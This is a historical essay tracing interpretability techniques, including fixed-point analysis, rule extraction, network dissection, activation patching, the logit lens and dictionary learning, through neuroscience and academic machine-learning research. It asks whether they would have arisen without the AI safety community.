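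Hinton also changed the training to make the weights easier to read. After every update he shrank each weight by 0.2%, so a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. As a side effect, the network sometimes split a single job between two similar units. This happened because the shrinking amounts to a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and one weight of 4 adds 16 to that sum, while two weights of 2 add only 8. Barez and colleagues list a similar modern method, training networks to use few weights so that people can interpret them.

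In a 1986 book chapter, Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described networks in which each unit helps to represent many different things. This is close to what interpretability researchers now call polysemanticity.

Neuroscientists became interested partly by accident. In January 1987 David Zipser, in San Diego, was training a network to add two vectors, which is similar to what the brain has to do to locate an object. If the eyes point 20° left and the object appears 10° to the right of where they are looking, it is 10° left of straight ahead. Zipser later recalled his surprise that the hidden units closely resembled cells that Richard Andersen had recorded in area 7a, a region towards the back of the monkey brain.

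Those cells had puzzled physiologists. Each one responds to light on a particular part of the retina, but the direction of the eyes changes how strongly it responds:

firing rate = G(eye position) × W(position on the retina)

*The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations* (Andersen and Zipser, 1988) describes a network with 100 inputs for the retina, four for eye position and, in one simulation, only nine hidden units. The trained units showed the same pattern as the parietal cells, but no single unit gave the object's position relative to the head, so a later stage would have to work it out from the whole group.

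They could also explain a detail of the recordings. When the eyes moved, some cells' background firing rose along with their response to light, while other cells' background firing rose as their response fell. In the network, a unit adds up its inputs to get a total *s* and then outputs

1 / (1 + e^(−s))

In an invented example, a light always adds 2 to *s*. If the eye position has set *s* to −4, the light raises the output from 0.02 to 0.12, a response of 0.10. At −2 the light raises it from 0.12 to 0.50, a response of 0.38, so background and response rise together. Near the top of the curve, the response shrinks as the background rises, from 0.38 if *s* starts at 0 to 0.10 if it starts at 2. A unit that only adds can therefore look as if it multiplies. The model never produced the peaked pattern that 22% of the recorded cells showed, and by Zipser's count it accounted for only about half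 the cells in the area.

Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski warned about this kind of comparison in the other well-known study of 1988, *Network model of shape-from-shading*. They trained a network to judge a surface's curvature from its shading. Many of its hidden units responded best to bars and edges, like the cells in visual cortex that physiologists usually describe as edge detectors, but the training images contained no sharp edges. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that the inputs a cell responds to are a poor guide to its function, and that researchers also need to know where its output goes, which they called the cell's projective field.

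In their course notes, *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) describe a network with 122 inputs, 27 hidden units and 24 outputs, trained on 2,000 images. From the outgoing weights, they could tell that some hidden units represented the direction of the curve and others represented whether the surface was convex or concave. A few apparently represented the ratio of the surface's two curvatures. The same three types appeared each time they trained the network from new random weights. This recurrence is a small-scale version of what the *Distill* group later called universality. Their use of outgoing weights also anticipates one of the group's tests of its curve detectors.

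Both pairs studied networks to learn about the brain, not for the networks' own sake. Sejnowski and Lehky thought a good model was one that suggested new experiments on the brain. Zipser planned to extend the method to other areas of cortex with money from the National Institutes of Health, according to a grant description on Grantome, a database of research funding. *A more biologically plausible learning rule than backpropagation* (1991), a follow-up study, kept the task but replaced the training method with one more like the brain's. Researchers with these aims had little reason to keep dissecting a network once they had a hypothesis about cortex from it.

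### Turning a network into a machine with states

Computer scientists had a different reason to look inside networks. A recurrent network feeds its activations back in at each step, so it can read a string one symbol at a time. In the early 1990s, C. Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and others trained such networks to accept or reject strings according to simple grammars, then tried to recover the grammar from the trained networks as explicit rules.

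The rules took the form of a finite-state automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them according to the next symbol. Omlin and Giles, in *Extraction of rules from discrete-time recurrent neural networks*, grouped the network's activations into clusters and treated each cluster as a state. Suppose a network has learned to accept strings of 0s and 1s that contain an odd number of 1s. In an invented example, one of its neurons stays near 0.1 after an even number of 1s and near 0.9 after an odd number. Feeding in each symbol from each cluster gives the whole machine:

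| Current cluster | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0.1 (reject) | Near 0.1 | Near 0.9 |
| Near 0.9 (accept) | Near 0.9 | Near 0.1 |

Someone can now check the rule by reading four entries. The machine will also handle a string of a million symbols, whereas small errors in the network's activations might build up over a string that long.

The choice of clusters is a weakness of the method. Finer or coarser clusters can give different machines that all agree with the training examples, so Omlin and Giles needed a way to choose among them. John Kolen, who studied the dynamics of such networks, argued in "Fool's Gold" that an observer who divides continuous activity into a few boxes can create states that the network doesn't have. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they choose how many features a sparse autoencoder should have.

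By 1991 a second group, Watrous and Kuhn, had also found a way to extract automata, which they described in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*. They worked for Siemens and for a defence research centre, both in Princeton, as was the NEC laboratory where Giles worked. Both groups also used the same unusual type of network. They may well have known of each other's work, so the two discoveries may not have been independent.

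The review *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* describes rule extraction as an active field since the early 1990s, and one group tried the method on a network trained on ordinary language. Giles returned to the subject with Wang, Zhang and colleagues in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), which gave credit scoring and medical diagnosis as fields where people need to check a model before using it. Barez and colleagues see a resemblance between this work and the search for circuits in language models. Rule extraction was as ambitious, since a successful extraction describes everything the network does. But the extracted automaton doesn't show how the weights produce each step, which a circuit is supposed to explain.

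### Finding where a network slows down

By the 2000s neuroscientists had better ways to train recurrent networks, and the networks' activity often resembled brain recordings. Slides from a 2016 talk at CRCNS, a computational neuroscience meeting, summarized the result as "It works!", followed by "We have no clue how it works". The talk then presented a solution that David Sussillo at Stanford and Omri Barak at Columbia had worked out a few years earlier.

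Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, treated the network as a physical system that moves through a space of possible states. Its state *x* is a list with one number per unit. If *J* holds the weights between units, *B* the weights on the inputs *u*, and *h* is an S-shaped function, the state changes at the rate

dx/dt = F(x) = −x + J·h(x) + B·u

A network with 1,000 units moves in 1,000 dimensions, and its path as a whole is too complicated to follow. But near a fixed point, where *F*(*x*) is zero and the state stops moving, its behaviour is almost linear and therefore easy to analyse. Running the network until it settles finds only the stable fixed points. To find the others as well, Sussillo and Barak defined a quantity that measures how fast the state is moving:

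q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

It is zero at every fixed point, stable or not, and positive everywhere else. They started from states that the network passes through during its task, adjusted each one to reduce *q*, and collected the points where it reached zero or became very small. Around each such point x*, a small displacement δ changes approximately as

dδ/dt = F′(x*)·δ + F(x*)

where *F*′ is the table of derivatives of *F*. The last term is zero at a fixed point and negligible at a slow one. The eigenvalues of *F*′ then show whether the displacement grows or shrinks in each independent direction.

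Their simplest example has only two dimensions:

F₁ = (1 − x₁²)·x₂

F₂ = x₁/2 − x₂

At (1, 0), *F* is (0, −½ + 1), or (0, 0.5), so *q* is 0.125 and this isn't a fixed point. But *q* is zero at (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½), so these are fixed points. At (0, 0) the table of derivatives has the rows (0, 1) and (½, −1), and its eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37. Displacements grow in one direction and shrink in the other, so the point is a saddle. At the other two points both eigenvalues are −1, so displacements shrink in every direction. The system is a switch with two resting positions, and the saddle lies on the boundary between the starting points that lead to one and those that lead to the other.

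#### The three-bit memory

They then applied the method to a network that had to store three bits. Its three inputs are zero except for brief pulses of +1 or −1. Each of its three outputs must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input, regardless of pulses on the other two. If the outputs are (−1, −1, −1) and a +1 pulse arrives on the first input, they should become (1, −1, −1) and stay there until another pulse arrives.

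The network had 1,000 units with random connections. Training changed only the weights leading from the units to the three outputs, which fed back into the network. Nobody had designed a mechanism for it. From 600 starting states, the search for low *q* found 26 fixed points:

- **Eight attractors**, where every small displacement dies away. There is one for each combination of three bits, and they lie roughly at the corners of a cube.
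- **Sixteen saddles with one unstable direction.** These lie between neighbouring corners. A cube has only 12 edges, so some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them.
- **Two points with four unstable directions.** Sussillo and Barak could find no obvious use for them.

The algorithm follows from this map. The network stores a memory by resting at a corner. A pulse pushes its state towards a neighbouring corner, and if the state passes the saddle, it settles at that corner. To test this, they increased the size of the pulse that should turn (−1, −1, −1) into (1, −1, −1). The state passed closer and closer to the saddle, until it crossed over and settled at the new memory. The test supports a causal explanation, since changing the input had the effect expected from the map.

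The method also worked on tasks without such a tidy set of memories. A 200-unit network had to produce waves at 51 frequencies. It had a single fixed point for each frequency, and the eigenvalues there closely matched the frequency of the wave. A 100-unit network had to output the average of the last two numbers it had received. It stored them on a sheet of slow points, where the state drifts too slowly to matter much during the task.

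Sussillo and Barak checked their account of the averaging network by replacing it with a series of linear systems, one for each slow point. The replacement stored the newest number well, with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but was worse at moving the previous number into the older slot, with a mean squared error of 0.074. For inputs between −1 and 1, the latter is a typical error of about 0.27. The linear systems therefore captured the mechanism but reproduced the network only roughly. The *Distill* group's handwritten curve circuit was a similar kind of test.

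Sussillo and Barak used the phrase "reverse-engineer" for their work years before the circuits programme began. The National Institutes of Health and two foundations that support neuroscience funded them. They admitted that their tasks were deliberately simple and that the method might not work on harder ones. According to the published version of their paper, Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, handled it for the journal, so at least one leading figure in deep learning knew of the approach early on.

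### From monkeys to restaurant reviews

The first important use of the method was on data from monkeys. In "Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex", Valerio Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) had monkeys watch a cloud of moving coloured dots. A cue indicated whether to report the main direction or the main colour. Recordings showed that both direction and colour information reached prefrontal cortex, contradicting the obvious theory that the brain blocks irrelevant information before it reaches the cells that decide.

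The team trained a recurrent network on the same task and looked for its slow points, which formed a line in each context. The network's position along the line recorded the evidence so far. The cue changed which input could move the state along the line. The irrelevant input still pushed the state off the line, but that displacement decayed and left the total unchanged. This explained how one group of brain cells can receive both kinds of information and use only one, which the recordings alone had not done.

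By 2019 Sussillo was at Google, and the same approach had been applied to language. In "Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics", Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained recurrent networks to tell whether reviews of restaurants and films were favourable. They again found a line of slow points. Words such as "great" and "awful" move the state in opposite directions along the line, while most words hardly move it. The state's final position determines the classification. The explanation is convincing, but the task requires little more than adding up scores for words. A 2020 follow-up by Maheswaranathan and Sussillo addressed the harder problem of how "not" changes the effect of the words after it.

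In another 2019 paper, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues compared many networks trained on the same tasks. They found that the shape of the activity varied with the type of network, but that the arrangement of fixed points was often the same. This appeared three months before *Zoom In* made its claim of universality. The two groups compared different things, so it isn't quite a multiple discovery, but it does show that the question of universality occurred to people from neuroscience.

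Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in "Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs", found that networks trained on many tasks reused the same pieces of computation across them. For example, several tasks that involved remembering an angle relied on a single ring of stable states. In networks whose units could only have positive activations, separate clusters of units carried out these pieces, and deleting a cluster harmed only the tasks that needed it. The networks could also learn a new task quickly by rearranging existing pieces. Circuits researchers similarly hope that a network consists of parts that people can identify and name.

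### How this differs from circuits work

The two traditions explain behaviour at different levels:

| | Fixed-point analysis | Circuits work |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Resting and slow states of the whole network | Features and the connections between them |
| Use of weights | All together, to calculate how nearby states move | A few at a time, to see what each connection does |
| Size of network | Usually 100 to 1,000 units | About 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1, and far more in language models |
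| Main aim | Usually to explain the brain | To explain the network |

The difference in the use of weights is reasonable because most connections in the three-bit network are random. A single weight there means nothing, and the mechanism is visible only in the behaviour of all the units together. Other neuroscientists did connect weights to behaviour. In 2018 Francesca Mastrogiuseppe and Srdjan Ostojic analysed networks whose weights have a simple enough overall structure to predict what the network will do. But they designed their networks to be simple, whereas Olah's group studied InceptionV1, an existing network, without simplifying it.

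The researchers' aim matters most for the counterfactual. A scientist who wants a hypothesis about prefrontal cortex is better off with a small network than a large one, because it is easier to understand and just as easy to compare with recordings. They would gain little from spending thousands of hours on a commercial image classifier. Barak's outlook was a partial exception. *Reverse engineering trained networks*, a Technion page about his research, begins by noting that engineers don't know how a phone translates between languages. It likens this to knowing the laws of evolution but not the biology of a particular organism. But the networks it then discusses are tools for studying the brain.

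### Doubts among neuroscientists

Some neuroscientists questioned whether their field's methods could explain any complicated system. In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried those methods on the 6502, a processor that engineers already understood completely. The chip has 3,510 transistors and ran early Atari video games. Jonas and Kording simulated it running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and recorded the activity of every transistor.

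They then removed the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Some removals stopped one game and left the other two working. A careless reader would conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong, although no part of the chip is. Other transistors seemed to respond to the brightness of a pixel on the screen, but this was also misleading. The methods found plenty of structure but did not reveal how the chip fetches instructions and does arithmetic.

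Interpretability researchers also delete parts of networks and look for what neurons respond to, so the warning applies to them. The *Distill* group's handwritten curve detectors are better evidence than any of the tests that failed on the chip. But they cover only one family of neurons, and most claims about features in language models still rest on what activates the features and what happens when someone raises or lowers their activation.

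In "On the importance of single directions for generalization" (2018), Ari Morcos, who had trained as a neuroscientist, and colleagues at DeepMind deleted units from image classifiers and measured how much accuracy fell. Units that responded clearly to one class of image were no more important than units with confusing responses. Neuroscientists had long concentrated on cells with clear preferences, and the result suggested that they might be overlooking much of what matters. It also gave a reason to study polysemantic neurons two years before *Zoom In*. The paper aimed to explain why some networks generalize while others memorize, and catastrophic risk played no part in it.

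In 2019, Timothy Lillicrap and Kording raised a more radical objection, that interpreting a trained network is the wrong goal. They argued that a few dozen lines of code can specify how a network learns, while the trained network may have millions of weights and no short description. They advised neuroscientists to study learning rules instead. If that view had prevailed, neuroscience would have had less to offer interpretability, even with good tools.

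### Whether neuroscience was heading for language models

Neuroscientists began studying language models early, without help from the safety community. "The neural architecture of language", by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021), compared 43 models with brain recordings from people reading or listening to sentences. The best models predicted nearly all the variation in brain responses that could be predicted given the noise in the recordings. The study used Zipser's approach on a much larger scale. It showed that models resemble the brain in some respects, but it did not explain how a model arrives at its next word.

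Fixed-point analysis was the more likely route to such an explanation, and by 2019 researchers had applied it to recurrent networks trained on film reviews. But transformers were already replacing recurrent networks in language work. A recurrent network applies the same rule at every step, so a researcher can look for states where it would stop changing. A transformer instead passes each token through a fixed number of different layers, so the method would have needed substantial rethinking before anyone could use it on GPT-3.

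Most of the people best placed to reverse-engineer language models worked on other things. Sussillo moved to Meta, where he worked on a wristband that lets people control a computer with muscle signals. Barak continued to study recurrent networks and the brain. Morcos later founded a company that selects training data for AI models. Their choices suggest that skill in reverse-engineering networks did not by itself lead people to study language models.

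Some who did move, such as Lindsey at Anthropic, had help from the safety community. Adam Shai, another neuroscientist, worked with the physicist Paul Riechers on small transformers that had learned to predict the output of a simple machine with hidden states. In 2024 they found that the residual stream encoded the probability that the machine was in each of its states. Their question descended from the one Giles and Omlin had asked, but Shai did the work as an affiliate of PIBBSS, a programme that brings people from other sciences into AI safety.

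Others stayed in neuroscience and used what Anthropic had found. In "Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory", Li Ji-An and colleagues (2024) compared induction heads with a standard psychological model of how people recall lists, and found that the two work in similar ways. Psychologists had the memory model long before 2021, but no one could make the comparison until someone had identified induction heads.

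Two advances from 2025, neither of which needed a large model, suggest that researchers in the older tradition are still productive and still mostly interested in brains. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* replaces the linear approximation around a fixed point with curved surfaces that capture more of the slow behaviour, and tests this on recurrent networks trained on behavioural tasks. Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar used networks with as few as one to four units to explain how individual people and animals make choices.

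Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, urged researchers to study AI systems as biologists study organisms, by locating parts and experimenting on them. They found that such work was gaining momentum in industry but that academic attention to it was "still limited". That two philosophers saw a need to recommend this approach in 2024 suggests that neuroscientists had not been moving steadily towards explaining large models.

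Without the safety community, neuroscientists would probably have studied language models at about the same time, but mainly to learn how similar they are to brains. Many more of them would have seen a reason to explain the models' computations after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and the models became important in themselves. They could have used established methods for deleting units, comparing networks and describing the activity of a whole network, but they would have had to work out for themselves how to break a transformer's computation into parts.

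## University research on vision and language models, and ideas found on both sides

University computer scientists were better placed than neuroscientists to explain modern networks because they already worked on the kinds of image classifiers and language models that interested the safety community. By early 2019, they had measured how many concepts the neurons of image networks respond to and had traced a small circuit in a language model. Over the next few years, researchers inside and outside the safety community arrived at several of the same techniques. The dates of this work and the contacts between the two groups are the closest thing to a direct test of whether those techniques would have been developed without a safety motive.

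### Counting concepts in image networks

Someone who looks at a feature visualization still has to decide what it shows. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgement with a score. The team, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), put together a collection of photographs with labels for nearly 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to whole objects. For each unit in a network, they marked the places where its activation was among its highest 0.5%. If M is the area they marked across all the photographs and L is the area with a given label, such as "dog", the score is

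overlap = (area in both M and L) / (area in either M or L)

If a unit marks 10,000 pixels, dogs cover 8,000, and 1,500 pixels are in both areas, the overlap is 1,500/16,500, or 0.09. The team counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap was above 0.04. This threshold is less lenient than it sounds, because a unit marks so little of the images that it can't score highly on a common concept. If dogs cover 5% of the images and the unit marks 0.5%, the overlap can be at most 0.1.

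The team checked the labels with human raters. For 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters agreed with a description that a person had written earlier. They accepted 71% of the automatic labels for those units, compared with 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. A unit scores badly if it responds to something missing from the list of concepts, even if its meaning is clear.

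The score let the team test whether single neurons are easier to interpret than mixtures of neurons. Suppose one neuron responds to dogs and another to cars. A rotation replaces them with two mixtures, such as their sum and their difference. The next layer can undo the mixing, so the network can classify images as well as before. Earlier research had found that random mixtures of neurons were as easy to interpret as single ones. But when Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of distinct concepts that its units matched fell by 80%. This was a reason to study individual neurons, three years before *Zoom In* argued for doing so.

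The American government's science and naval research agencies helped pay for the work, along with Toyota, Google and Amazon. A score that works on any network suits a conference paper, and the team used theirs to compare many networks. Networks that had learned to recognise places contained more detectors than networks that had learned to recognise objects. Batch normalization, a common way of speeding up training, reduced the number of detectors. The *Distill* group instead studied one network in depth.

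In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, the MIT group (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tested what the 512 units did in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. The units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and eight colours. Nobody had labelled aeroplanes in the training data, yet one unit could pick them out of a different set of photographs with 85.6% accuracy.

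The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. When they were removed, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy across all 365 kinds of scene hardly changed. When the team kept those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. The study also found that the units with the clearest meanings were important to many kinds of scene. Morcos and colleagues had found in 2018 that such units were no more important than others, but they had measured the effect on overall accuracy, which can hide a unit's importance to a single class.

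The group ran similar tests on networks that generate images. *GAN Dissection* (2018) reports that switching off 20 of 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from pictures of conference rooms, depending on which 20 the researchers chose. Tables and chairs only shrank, perhaps because the network had learned that a conference room always has them.

These experiments explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts, so they count as mechanistic interpretability. They don't show how the weights build a snow detector from simpler features.

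### Two units that track grammatical number

A group of neuroscientists and language researchers analyzed a language model down to its weights. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. By 2018 researchers knew that recurrent networks could handle this kind of agreement almost as well as people, but they disagreed about whether the networks were following grammar or using shortcuts. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked inside one to find out, in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*.

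Their network had 1,300 units and had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles. They removed one unit at a time by fixing its activation at zero, then checked whether the network still preferred the right form of the verb. Only two units consistently reduced it to about the level of guessing on the hardest sentences:

| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
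|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject: "the boys near the car greet" | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| Singular subject: "the boy near the cars greets" | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |

The network was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in which each unit has a memory cell *c* that two gates control. At each word the cell becomes

new c = f × (old c) + i × (candidate value)

The forget gate *f* and the input gate *i* take values between 0 and 1. To remember whether the subject is singular or plural, a unit should store that information when the subject appears, then keep *f* near 1 and *i* near 0 until the verb. In an invented example, "boy" sets the cell to −0.9. If *f* is 0.95 and *i* is 0 for the next three words, the cell still holds −0.77 at the verb. If *f* were 0.5, only −0.11 would remain. The two units' gates followed this pattern closely.

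Lakretz and colleagues searched for units that tracked sentence structure and found one, unit 1150, whose activity stays high from the subject to the main verb and then drops sharply. Its weights were strongly positive to the forget gates of the two number units and strongly negative to their input gates. All four weights were more than seven standard deviations from the average incoming weight. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore preserves the stored number and prevents the nouns between the subject and the verb from overwriting it.

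This is a circuit in the sense that *Zoom In* made popular. The paper calls it a "neural circuit" and describes its aim as "mechanistic understanding". It appeared a year before *Zoom In* and cites nothing by Olah. Olah had started reading weights in 2018 but had not yet published the results, so the two groups seem to have reached the approach independently, in different kinds of network.

The explanation is incomplete. Ten other units store whether the most recent noun is singular or plural, which is enough for easy sentences. The study did not explain how these units interact with the two main ones, or how unit 1150 detects that a subject's verb has not yet appeared. Removing unit 988 had little effect on the network's performance on sentences from real text. But the main findings also appeared in networks that started training from different random weights.

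Yair Lakretz worked at a brain-imaging centre near Paris, and several of his co-authors worked at Facebook. They predicted that the human brain would show a similar division between long-range and short-range units, and planned to test this. Their follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), compared networks with people on sentences with one dependency nested inside another. Like the neuroscientists who studied small recurrent networks, they returned to studying the brain once they had a hypothesis about it. They did not try to explain the rest of the language model.

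### Language researchers find an audience, 2016–2020

Lakretz's group belonged to a growing field. Saphra and Wiegreffe date focused studies of linguistic structure in neural networks to 2016, when Tal Linzen and colleagues introduced the test with misleading nouns. Many of these researchers struggled at first to find an audience. Then transformers took over one language task after another, and people in the field wanted to know why they worked so well. The first BlackboxNLP workshop, held in Brussels in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the main language-processing conferences. In 2020 the field's leading conference, ACL, added a track for interpretability and analysis.

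Most of this research used probes, but some of it already tested causes. At the 2018 workshop, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues reported adjusting a network's hidden state in the middle of a sentence to preserve information about whether the subject was singular or plural. The network then made fewer agreement errors.

People in the rest of machine learning often missed such work. At a leading machine-learning conference in 2020, more than three times as many papers cited work from the main computer-vision conference as cited work from any of the main language conferences. Olah's group came from computer vision, so it is not surprising that the safety researchers who followed it into language models later repeated some results language researchers had already published.

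This growth didn't depend on worry about catastrophe. It is harder to tell whether the techniques both communities now use would exist without the safety community, because that community has often received credit for them.

### Activation patching

The idea behind activation patching came from medical statistics. Suppose a drug gives people headaches, so they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their illness. Causal mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads like the aspirin to find out which parts of the language model GPT-2 were responsible for gender bias.

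In their example, GPT-2 continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1% of the time, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio is 13.1. To find out which components carry the difference, the researchers left "nurse" in the sentence but gave one component the activation it has for "man". Writing *y* for the ratio, they calculated

indirect effect = y("nurse", one component from "man") / y("nurse") − 1

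If the patch raises the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, for instance, the indirect effect is 1. A researcher can run the same sentence through the same network with and without the patch, whereas a patient can't both take and not take a drug. In a related test on the small version of GPT-2, patching 10 attention heads had as much effect as patching all 144.

Researchers at Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI used similar interventions to study logic in the language model BERT (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*). Dancing entails moving, but "not" reverses the direction, so not moving entails not dancing. After ordinary training on such problems, BERT got only 2.2% of the examples with "not" right. Extra training raised this to 90.0%. The researchers asked whether BERT had then learned the rule, which is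 to find the relation between the two words and reverse it if "not" is present.

If BERT uses this rule, it must store the relation between the words somewhere. Replacing that stored relation with one from another example should change the answer as the rule predicts. The team found that BERT behaved this way on large subsets of the examples. This is a stricter use of patching than Vig's because it tests a complete description of the algorithm instead of measuring how much each part matters.

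Both papers date from April 2020. Geiger and colleagues cite Vig's work, and both groups cite Giulianelli's 2018 experiment, so the papers were not entirely independent. One group wanted to understand bias, the other wanted to understand logic, and neither gave catastrophic risk as a reason. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) lists two more groups that had used similar methods by 2021.

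#### From bias to facts

The version that made patching famous came in February 2022. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to find where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They ran the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times: once normally, once with random noise added to the words "The Space Needle", and once with the noise but with a single internal activation restored to its normal value. The importance of that activation is

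P("Seattle", noise, one activation restored) − P("Seattle", noise)

Across 1,000 facts, noise reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The team then changed the weights of a single layer to insert false facts. In about 96% of rephrased prompts, the false answer became more likely than the true one.

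This work was partly funded by safety money, since three of its authors had a grant for AI alignment research from Open Philanthropy. Two of them also had money from the American military's research agency. But David Bau had led *Network Dissection*, and Yonatan Belinkov had been one of Vig's co-authors. Both had been explaining networks for years for reasons other than safety, so much of the work might well have gone ahead without the grant.

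Safety researchers took up the method later. In November 2022 a team at Redwood Research published a study of how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The team improved on the method by using path patching, which changes only the signal that one component sends to another, so it can trace a route through the network. Neel Nanda's popular guide for newcomers credited Meng's paper with introducing activation patching, an error that Saphra and Wiegreffe correct.

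Activation patching's many names are a sign of its scattered history. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list four others: interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) groups Vig's, Geiger's, Meng's and Redwood's methods as one family, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating Geiger's "interchange intervention" and "activation patch" as synonyms.

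Patching has since become the standard way to measure causal importance in the field, but it can miss components that matter. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) traces this to a problem in the quantity that researchers calculate, which combines a component's own effect with its interactions with other components:

measured effect = effect through the component alone + interaction

The two can partly cancel. The paper analyses the problem in the terms of mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues brought into language research.

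### Reading out a prediction early

A transformer normally turns its residual stream into word probabilities only after the last layer. In August 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, tried applying that final step after earlier layers of GPT-2 as well, a method now known as the logit lens. If hₗ is the vector after layer l and U is the table that turns vectors into scores for words, the early prediction is

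pₗ = softmax(U · normalized hₗ)

For the Space Needle prompt, "Seattle" might have a probability of 1% after layer 20, 30% after layer 35 and 80% at the end (these numbers are invented). The method needs no training and little computing power.

Four months later, Mor Geva and colleagues at Tel Aviv University and the Allen Institute posted a related method online. They studied the neurons inside each layer. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and multiplying this vector by U shows which words the neuron makes more likely. They published a fuller account in 2022, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite both it and the blog post as sources for the logit lens. Given the short gap, the two projects were probably under way at the same time.

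It is hard to say which community should get credit for the blog post. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, but it reads as the work of someone curious about GPT-2. The idea seems to have been fairly easy to find for anyone who spent time looking at a transformer's layers. The method's weakness, like a probe's, is that later layers may not use what it finds.

### Dictionary learning

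Sparse autoencoders have the longest history outside the safety community. In 1996 the vision researchers Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of basic patterns that they could combine, a few at a time, to rebuild any small patch of a photograph. The patterns their program found looked like short edges at different angles, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. This method is called dictionary learning, and the set of patterns is the dictionary.

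By the 2010s language researchers were applying the same idea to word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2018) used it to separate the meanings of ambiguous words. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, give the example of "apple", whose vector is roughly

apple = 0.09 dessert + 0.11 organism + 0.16 fruit + 0.22 mobile and IT + 0.42 other

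These older vectors were the same in every sentence. A transformer produces a new vector for each occurrence of a word, and Yun's group, at Facebook and the University of California, Berkeley, learned a dictionary for those. Olshausen was a co-author, as was Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in deep learning. With *x* for a vector from BERT, Φ for the dictionary and α for the strengths of its entries, they alternated between two steps:

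1. keep Φ fixed and choose α ≥ 0 to minimize ½‖x − Φα‖² + λ Σ αᵢ
2. keep α fixed and adjust Φ to reduce the remaining error

The first step solves a small optimization problem for every vector. A sparse autoencoder instead uses a trained network to estimate the strengths in a single pass, which makes the method easier to use on billions of words.

Many of the dictionary entries had clear meanings. One responded to "left" as a verb, as in "he left the house". A simple classifier using only this entry's strength in layer 4 scored 96.5 out of 100 at telling the verb from other uses, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. Another entry responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". In layer 10, 95.5% of the 200 words that activated it most fitted this description, compared with none in layer 6.

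The team also tested an entry for runs of adjectives by editing a sentence. The entry's strength was 9.5 for the original, 8.2 when the adjectives were made negative, 5.3 when most of them were hidden, and zero for an unrelated sentence. Another entry responded to repeated text, whatever the words were, and the team suggested studying how attention produced this response. Nine months later, Anthropic described induction heads, which continue repeated text, in a different kind of transformer.

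Safety researchers returned to the subject after Anthropic's 2022 paper on superposition. That December, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture, a London company with a safety mission, posted early results with sparse autoencoders on an AI-safety forum. Hoagy Cunningham's paper, with Sharkey as a co-author, followed in September 2023, and Anthropic's came out in October. The two groups worked separately but were responding to the same problem in the same community. Their agreement shows that the result was achievable once safety researchers wanted it, but not that anyone else would have looked for it.

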